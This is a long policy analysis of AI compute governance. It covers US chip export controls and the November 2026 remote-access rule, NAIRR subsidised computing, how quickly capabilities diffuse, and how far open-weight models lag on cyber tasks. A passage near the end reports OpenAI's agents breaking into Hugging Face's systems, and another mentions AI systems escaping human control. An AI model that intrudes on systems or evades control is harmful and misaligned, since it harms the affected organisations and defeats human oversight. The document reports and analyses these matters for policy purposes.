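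Allocation means changing who has compute and for what purpose. A government might use it to speed up beneficial research, spread compute more evenly within or between countries, alter the overall pace of AI development, or join others in one very large project. Subsidies such as NAIRR and the Genesis Mission are forms of allocation. The committee that gives the Ohio researcher supercomputer time and the BIS official who decides on a shipment to Malaysia both affect who has compute, but only the official can leave someone with less than they could have bought.

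Enforcement would work through the hardware itself. Chipmakers could limit how many chips a buyer can connect, which would cap the size of a training run. Or several parties might each hold a digital key, so that a risky run could start only if all of them agreed. Some of these ideas still need basic research. Existing US controls depend instead on licences and penalties.

The 19 people who wrote the paper, some of them OpenAI staff, disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable. They warned that compute governance could invade privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. They recommended safeguards, including excluding small-scale computing, which would exempt most university work.

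### From the 2022 controls to H200 sales

BIS began by restricting exports of advanced chips, supercomputer equipment and chip-making tools to China in October 2022. It also limited what US citizens could do to help Chinese firms make such chips. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. Shortly before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*.

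The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by replacing the test of connection speed with one of performance density, roughly a chip's processing power divided by its area. The new test also stops buyers from getting round the limit by combining many small chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). To discourage resale, BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

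The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement that sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners had the easiest terms, and many other countries faced limits on the number of chips that approved data centres could import. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added the first export control on model weights. This control applied only to the most advanced closed models, since a licence requirement makes little sense for weights that anyone can download.

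The rule had little direct effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Parts of the approach survived in agreements with individual countries. In these agreements, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the administration asked for many of the same security measures and customer checks in return for more chips.

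In January 2026 the government relaxed its policy on sales to China. BIS had until then refused licences for advanced chips by default. BIS (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for a middle range of chips, including Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The seller must show that making chips for China won't take factory capacity away from American customers, that the buyer has adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

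That change covered buyers located in China and Macau. On 31 May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere still needed licences. So a Chinese company could apply for a licence to import H200s, with some hope of success, or apply for one to buy them for a subsidiary in Malaysia. It could also rent H200s in Malaysia from someone else, apparently without a licence.

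### How the November 2026 rule works

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. Its main test is whether a foreign data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's power:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers involved

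An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The result is the same for 16-bit numbers, on which it performs about half as many operations. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP with its 758th H100. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or four racks of its GB300 system, would also be enough. The Diffusion Rule had let each customer import more than twice the threshold amount each year without a licence.

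At the speed assumed for the Ohio project, 758 H100s would take about 240 days to complete the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run described in the background section. A Chinese company just under the threshold could therefore adapt large models and serve many users, but it would struggle to train a model close to today's frontier.

Suppose the engineer's company in Shenzhen wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data centre that still has to buy them.

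1. The chips add up to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. Splitting the order between Malaysia and Thailand wouldn't help if the two sites shared work over a network, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together.
2. The company has its headquarters in China, one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, so it is covered. Renting through a subsidiary in Singapore or through a middleman makes no difference. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control can even apply when the customer has no Chinese owner but is training a model for a Chinese company.
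3. The firm selling the chips must find out who the data centre's customers are, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
4. The seller applies for a licence. BIS decides case by case, but hasn't explained what it will consider for data centres, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes.

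A data centre that buys the chips for permitted customers and later brings in the Shenzhen company needs BIS's authorisation for that change of use too, even if the chips' current owner had no part in importing them. Data centres that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS hasn't made clear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

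The Malaysian data centre would need a licence for another reason. BIS now requires one for advanced chips going to buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. About 45 countries are now subject to such a requirement. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if their supplier sends BIS monthly reports. They aren't exempt from the data-centre test, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could import the chips without a licence but couldn't then rent 1,000 of them to the company in Shenzhen.

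The law firm Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, while Legal 500 describes a continuation of favourable treatment. Both descriptions seem fair because most shipments need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve applications, and some approved companies don't need a licence.

The main exception to the data-centre test is for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos to users. The data centre must provide computing only for that purpose, and the seller must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, could presumably use the exception to rank videos but not to train a chatbot. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

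BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A factory doesn't need a licence for an advanced chip if it can show that the chip isn't meant for data centres. It now has fewer ways to show this if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, one of the five new countries or certain others.

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's country tiers and its control on model weights. Companies no longer face a licence requirement written specifically for sending a closed frontier model's weights to a server abroad. The government may still be able to intervene in particular cases, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

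### What stays outside the controls

None of this restricts a US university's domestic allocation. The data-centre test applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a chip in an Illinois supercomputer. A university can also buy chips for its own campus without a BIS licence. Separate, older rules govern whether a foreign student may receive controlled technology there.

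The same wording in the November rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Moving that business from Malaysia to the United States would be an odd result, but the government may prefer it because American authorities can more easily inspect data centres at home.

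If cloud companies had to identify their customers, the government could at least learn who those customers were. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It does not appear to have issued a final version. The identity requirement rests on an order that President Trump signed at the end of his first term, so the department could probably revive it without new legislation.

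Congress has been slower to act than BIS. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over cloud access to chips. BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale, but it hasn't become law and will lapse in January if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it.

The annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, is another route. For fiscal 2026, senators added the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and similar countries. Congress left it out of the final law. The H200 policy's condition on factory capacity has a similar purpose, but BIS can drop it whenever it changes the policy. It is unclear whether the fiscal 2027 bill will include any chip provisions.

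### How well the controls hold up

Smuggling is the most obvious problem. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and said that some of the chips may have gone to China. That remains an allegation, but if a tenth of the chips by value did go to China, buyers there would have received $1.2 billion worth from a single source.

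Supporters can reply that controls may work even if some chips are smuggled. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, and a developer needs thousands of them in one place to train a large model. The licence requirement for the five new countries should make smuggling harder. A plan to require data centres in Malaysia to disclose their chip imports and power use, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), should also help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose that chips confirm their own location, so that an inspector could tell if one had moved.

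Renting was probably a bigger gap than smuggling, because it seemed to be legal. Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and he attributed a lot of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The November rule deals with renting directly, but a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without a licence. That wouldn't help much with training one large model, which requires fast connections between the chips, but it would work well for answering customers' questions or running many small experiments, since each site could work on its own.

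The low threshold also weakens one of the four features in Sastry and colleagues' argument, that compute is detectable. Frontier training runs are easy to detect, but the rule begins to apply at a much smaller scale. With their servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt. In 2025 BIS suggested that exporters look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. Nobody can spot a one-megawatt tenant in a large data centre from satellite pictures or electricity bills, so BIS has to depend on the data centre's own customer records.

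BIS has limited means to check those records. It has to license shipments to about 45 countries and watch for restricted use of data centres everywhere else. The rule gives most of the checking to the companies that sell chips and servers. Supporters would say this is the benefit of having few suppliers, because BIS doesn't need to inspect every data centre if Nvidia and a handful of server makers risk heavy penalties for careless sales. But those companies also earn money from each sale, and a data-centre operator that lies convincingly about its customers could deceive an honest supplier.

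Ownership is also hard to police. In 2025 BIS extended controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change until November 2026 (BIS, 2025). It has since prolonged the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). The new rule requires a seller to look into who owns a data centre's customers, but the similar rule for affiliates of blacklisted companies isn't in force.

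The courts could weaken enforcement further. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS regulate all of the services that the new rule covers. BIS also now maintains that its 2023 control always required a licence for chips if a covered company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing remotely, and it has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument in court, at least about its past conduct. The rule's limits on future shipments look safer from legal challenge, because shipping a chip is clearly an export.

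Controls may also help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks. The counterargument is that wanting to replace Nvidia is not enough to do it, because China's factories can't buy the best chip-making machines and the November rule makes it harder for its designers to have their chips made abroad. BIS has also tried to limit demand for Chinese chips, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules.

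The H200 policy suggests that the government isn't sure how strong this reply is. People who favour the sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them. If that is right, tight limits on renting the same chips make dependence less likely. But if Chinese substitutes are too few or too weak, as the case for the limits assumes, it is hard to see why BIS should license H200s for China at all. BIS could compromise by licensing enough sales to keep Chinese developers on American hardware but not enough to let them catch up. To do that, it would need to know how many good chips China can make, and outsiders' estimates vary a lot.

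The harm to friendly countries may be the hardest problem to answer. Protests from partners and allies contributed to the end of the Diffusion Rule. The new rule affects fewer countries, but they include Singapore and Brazil, neither of which is an adversary. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers also face immediate disruption because they can't qualify as "authorized" under the new terms for factories and need individual approval from BIS. Supporters can point out that BIS will consider how well a country enforces its own export rules, so governments can earn easier treatment.

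That helps governments more than it helps their researchers. A Brazilian university that orders eight H100s for a medical project now has to wait for its supplier to get an American licence, although it poses no obvious risk and its order is about 1% of the data-centre threshold. An American cloud company can bring thousands of the same chips into Brazil if its supplier files monthly reports. The university may well rent from that company instead.

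## The case for accepting diffusion and preparing for it

The remote-access rule may keep a Chinese company from renting enough chips for a very large training run, but it can't stop the same run from getting cheaper. Some researchers conclude that governments can delay the spread of a particular AI capability but not prevent it. They want governments to use the delay to build defences and train people, and see public access programmes as one way to do so.

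### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or create a biological weapon, but she doubts that governments can keep such abilities scarce for more than a couple of years.

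Toner's argument depends on what a government is trying to control. If it wants to know who is building the most advanced AI, it has what she calls a frontier target. Frontier models need more and more compute, so officials can watch a few very large data centres. Stopping a novice from hacking the power grid is a fixed-capability target. The skill needed for that attack stays roughly the same while the cost of a model that has it keeps falling. Officials would therefore have to monitor ever smaller computers, which she thinks would be invasive and ineffective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

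Toner proposes that governments treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Defenders would then know what attackers will soon be able to do, and could use the time to help power companies improve their security, build the best available AI into common defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Several of these measures don't require AI. Toner offers them only as a sketch because she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work of this kind to complement limits on AI capabilities.

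A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, or by forecasting it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner therefore accepts some limits on access. She also suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. If so, they disagree with her less than they appear to in public debate.

### Why a given capability gets cheaper

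Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of the process. A developer spends i dollars on compute. Hardware turns the money into b = f_h(i) operations, and training methods turn the operations into performance, p = f_a(b). Together,

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Chips deliver more operations per dollar each year, and better methods get more performance from each operation. This has two effects:

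- The access effect: a fixed level of performance costs less to reach, so more organisations can reach it.
- The performance effect: a fixed budget buys better performance, so the leaders can move on to new capabilities.

Suppose a company spends $100 million to train the first model that can find serious software flaws by itself. The number of years until others can train an equal model on a smaller budget is ln($100 million ÷ that budget) ÷ ln(the factor by which the training cost falls each year).

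| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

At the threefold rate, a university with $1 million could train such a model after 4.2 years. By then, $100 million would buy the company what would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the university would have the capability but still be far behind. Leading developers also increase their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

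The cost of training a model to a given level of performance seems to fall by a factor of three to four each year, judging by examples from Pilz and colleagues, but the rate is uncertain. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. The company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years, or a factor of 3.2 a year.

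For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the compute needed about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. If the computing power a dollar buys also doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report, costs fall by about three-quarters a year. The $100 million model would then cost $1 million after 3.3 years. With the chip trend held fixed, the interval for methods gives a range of 2.3 to 4.9 years.

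These estimates use data from 2023 or earlier, and the compute needed to reach a given capability may be falling faster now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eleventh as much. If both figures are right, the compute needed fell much faster than sixteenfold a year. But the GPT-5 estimate could be badly wrong, and a developer can save compute by training on a stronger model's answers (distillation). The comparison is a reason to take the faster rates in the table seriously, but it doesn't establish any of them.

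### How far behind open-weight models are

Falling costs alone would take years to bring a $100 million capability within a small team's reach. Open-weight release can make it available within months, because another wealthy developer trains a comparable model and releases the weights for free. If training costs fall threefold a year, that developer would still have to spend about $69 million after four months.

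In May 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. That is a generous test, and the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model has to have the higher score.

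Epoch AI also measured the gap as 8 points on its index. In a separate analysis, it found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

The true gap may be larger still. Epoch warned that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost half. It also noted that tests could exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside services that may make them perform worse.

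Hacking matters most for the buffer argument, and here the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.
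- In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and none includes active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier.

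Later figures don't show a steady trend. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. On general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

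Government action may also affect the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that tighter chip rules and American companies' defences against distillation could widen it to about nine months. This is a forecast, but it weakens the claim that governments can't affect the speed of diffusion.

The lag also depends on developers choosing to publish their weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow at once, and smaller teams would have to wait for training costs to fall.

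### Wide adoption and a broad skill base

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives an economic reason to prefer wide access. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained lasting advantages from technologies such as electricity and computers more by spreading them through the whole economy than by inventing them first. To spread a technology this way, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to particular industries.

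One of his cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in new science-based industries such as chemicals, but American firms spread machine tools through far more of their economy, helped by a larger pool of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chip, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms used computers more widely, and American universities trained more programmers.

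Ding's argument favours programmes that teach thousands of people to use and adapt AI over those that help one laboratory reach a result a few months early. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers a small modern example. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers credit their recent success in finding security flaws to better models and to their own improved methods for steering them and filtering out false reports. An organisation with the same model but less skilled staff would presumably have found fewer real flaws.

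The historical cases are few, and the technologies in them took decades to spread. If AI speeds up AI research, a country six months ahead might extend its lead before wide adoption makes much difference. Ding's argument also partly supports chip controls. A country needs a lot of chips to run AI across its whole economy, so the controls could slow China's adoption even if its best developers stay close to the frontier.

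### When a subsidy matters most

If a comparable open-weight model will arrive four months after a closed one, a subsidy most affects who has the capability during those four months. Suppose a closed model that can find flaws in medical devices appears in January, and an open-weight model that can do the same appears in May. Until May, a security researcher at a small university needs access to the closed model. Free time on a supercomputer wouldn't help her before then, because she would have no model with that ability to run on it.

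NAIRR's ordinary timetable is too slow for this. If the researcher applies on 1 January, she may not have her accounts until mid-April, which leaves her two or three weeks. A start-up project would give her about three months, if a company offers the model that way. NAIRR could save more time by approving defensive researchers in advance.

Careless access would also do the most harm during this period, because attackers can't yet download an equally capable model. Vetting users, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their strongest cyber models, therefore fits the buffer argument well.

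After May, the subsidy affects the spread of the capability much less, because attackers and defenders can both download an open-weight model that has it. Running one can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models, although DeepSeek's model got less far. The researcher may still need public machines to examine a large model's internals or adapt it for hospitals. What she learned between January and May will also help her with the next model, so spending on training researchers should hold its value longer than spending on model credits.

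### Whether defences can be ready in time

Critics reply that four to seven months is too short. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, who points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change its tactics in a week.

Firefox is an example of how quickly defenders can act. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, so the April total was about 14 times its earlier monthly rate.

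But a fix protects people only once they install it, and the published code can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them without human help. By October an open-weight model could do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

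Mozilla can respond by sending out updates sooner after it publishes the code. A hospital has a harder problem because it may run old equipment that it can't update without interrupting care. It couldn't replace that equipment in four months, even with unlimited free access to the best model.

Toner answers that preparation can start before the capability exists. She argued in 2025 that companies already had clear warning from their own tests of models that could help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun. Many defences also work against more than one threat. A hospital that keeps offline backups and has practised working without computers will cope better with a cyberattack whichever model is used, and it can take these steps before anyone knows which model poses the threat.

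Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says such tools can stop millions more attacks, a claim Papadatos calls overstated.

The critics are right that a government that starts work only when a frontier model appears will usually be too late. Toner concedes that even an early start may fail. Somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive within a few years. She still argues that time spent on defences will do more good than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

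### Whether the newest capabilities are the dangerous ones

Another objection is that the worst dangers come from the newest models' capabilities. If so, preparing for last year's capabilities would not address those dangers, and governments should concentrate on the few companies at the frontier.

Toner thinks chip controls could limit how many organisations can build frontier models, and she is much less confident that societies can adapt to AI systems that escape human control. Pilz and colleagues also want governments to oversee the largest developers, since most dangerous capabilities will probably appear there first.

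Misuse by criminals is different, because the danger depends on how many people have the capability as well as how advanced it is. Three companies may have a powerful new hacking model and monitor its use, but a year later thousands of people may have an equally capable model on their own machines. It is then more likely to reach someone who wants to attack a hospital, and nobody can withdraw it.

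The leaders will have better models by then, and defenders can use them to find flaws before weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity but may fail in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design. They advise governments to identify such capabilities early and prepare to restrict them. Governments can therefore accept diffusion in general while strictly controlling a few capabilities.

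Some of those capabilities may never be developed at the frontier companies. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly as much as two of the Ohio researcher's runs. They expect that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. A university group could be the first to build one, and if it published the weights immediately, as NAIRR's rules encourage, there would be no buffer unless somebody had anticipated the danger.

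## Is the subsidised computing enough to build an advanced system?

NAIRR gives no researcher enough computing to train a general-purpose model close to today's frontier, and the gap is so wide that errors in the estimates hardly matter. Researchers can train small models from scratch, adapt large open-weight ones and build some specialised scientific models. New federal machines could let a few teams do more.

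### CSET's estimate for 2024

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated how much computing the NAIRR pilot offered in its first months. It looked at the six federally funded resources available at the time, which had about 29,000 GPUs, 27,500 ordinary processors and six specialised AI systems. Together they could perform 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Most of the GPUs were much slower than an H100, so the total was equivalent to only about 5,000 H100s.

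CSET then estimated how much of this capacity AI projects had received by multiplying each system's speed by the time allocated on it. The 3.3 million GPU or node hours came to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding 750,000 hours that NAIRR hadn't assigned to a particular system. At their combined speed, the systems could have done this much computation in under ten days. AI projects received a small share of the capacity because the systems also served other kinds of science.

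According to CSET, the whole allocation would probably have been enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. A team with sole use of all the hardware could have trained GPT-4 in about 64 days, but NAIRR would never give one team all of it.

Even these figures are too high, because CSET assumed that the hardware would run at full speed, which it almost never does. At 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate for a large training run, the allocation comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which might not be enough to train GPT-3.5. Summit, an Oak Ridge machine due to close in October 2024, supplied 87.5% of the capacity. Only projects that needed at least a fifth of Summit could use it, so it was little use to groups with modest experiments.

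### The same calculation for 2026

The January 2026 catalogue that Dahan and colleagues presented no longer includes Summit, the pilot's only machine large enough for a very big training run. The capacity of the pilot's other hardware has more than tripled from about 0.47 exaFLOPS in 2024. Five newer systems, with 1,360 H100 or Grace Hopper chips in total, can perform about 1.35 exaFLOPS, and 872 older A100s add roughly 0.27.

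The table compares several amounts of computing with Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in mid-2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. The other figures are calculated from chip specifications and CSET's total.

| Computing | FLOP at full speed | FLOP at 40% of full speed | The 40% figure as a share of Grok 4 |
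| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four H100s for a year | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Everything NAIRR had allocated in CSET's estimate | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |
| Chips at the November 2026 export threshold, for a year | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.9% |
| All five newer NAIRR systems, for a year | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.4% |

Even at full speed, the 2024 allocation would provide less than 1% of the computing used to train Grok 4. At the 40% rate, the five newer systems would need 29 years to train a model of that size, even if NAIRR had exclusive use of them. They are also in five different places, so they couldn't easily share one large training run. Vista in Texas, the largest of the five, would need about 300 days for the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run described in the background section.

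The export threshold for foreign data centres with Chinese customers is equivalent to 758 H100s, while Vista has 608 comparable chips. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still rent more H100s in one data centre than a NAIRR researcher could find in any one of the five systems. Chips at the threshold, running at full speed for a year, would do about seven times as much work as the whole 2024 allocation.

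Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 could be wrong, since companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Even if the true figure were a fifth of the estimate, the 2024 allocation would be only about 3% of that true figure. Other developers have probably reached a similar scale. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it marks this as speculative. It also projected, by extending past trends, that around 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

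The companies can also repeat such runs. In December 2025 the largest AI data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs each month, according to Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the world had the equivalent of 12 million to 16 million working H100s at the end of that year. The five NAIRR systems have about one ten-thousandth of that number.

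The gap between NAIRR's computing power and that used to train frontier models will grow unless the government keeps buying machines. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if NAIRR kept the same hardware, the share of a frontier training run it could supply would fall by about 80% each year. It could still train better models over time as training becomes more efficient.

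### What academics have to work with

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, according to a survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported the survey, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) repeated the figure in November. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. At 41% of the respondents' institutions, a researcher couldn't spread one job over several machines.

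The fifty people who answered messages on Twitter and Slack are a small and possibly unusual sample, and about 60% of them were doctoral students. But published papers point to the same number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median paper on large general-purpose models at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024 used four GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers on language processing and found that the median hardware in 2025 could perform 1,248 trillion operations a second, exactly the rated speed of four A100s.

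Both studies include papers from companies and rely on papers that state their hardware, which many don't. Papers can also understate what a project used. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with survey answers from their first authors, 46% of whom reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. Some had left out experiments or described only the setup that ran most of them.

A few researchers have far more than four GPUs. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which covered companies as well as universities, 15 of the 229 people who reported how many GPUs they had access to accounted for 86% of the total.

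Four H100s running for a year could train a model with 8 billion weights on about a trillion tokens. Most academics have slower chips and can't keep them for a year, so Khandelwal and colleagues tested what was possible in less time. Pythia-1B, a small open language model, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four A100s could repeat the training in 18 days, using less than half as many GPU days. With ordinary settings, the four A100s would have needed 41 days.

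The savings came from better use of the hardware. The software translated the training program into faster code for the chip, divided the model's data among the GPUs, and recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them. The researchers tried many combinations of these methods and estimated the full training time from a few timed steps of each, so a real run could be slower.

Training the largest Pythia model tested, which has 6.9 billion weights, would take 170 days on the same four GPUs or 32 days on eight H100s. The H100 run would use about 6,100 GPU hours and cost about $18,000 at $3 an hour. Few of the academics in the survey could have done this on their own machines, but they could plausibly request that much computing from NAIRR.

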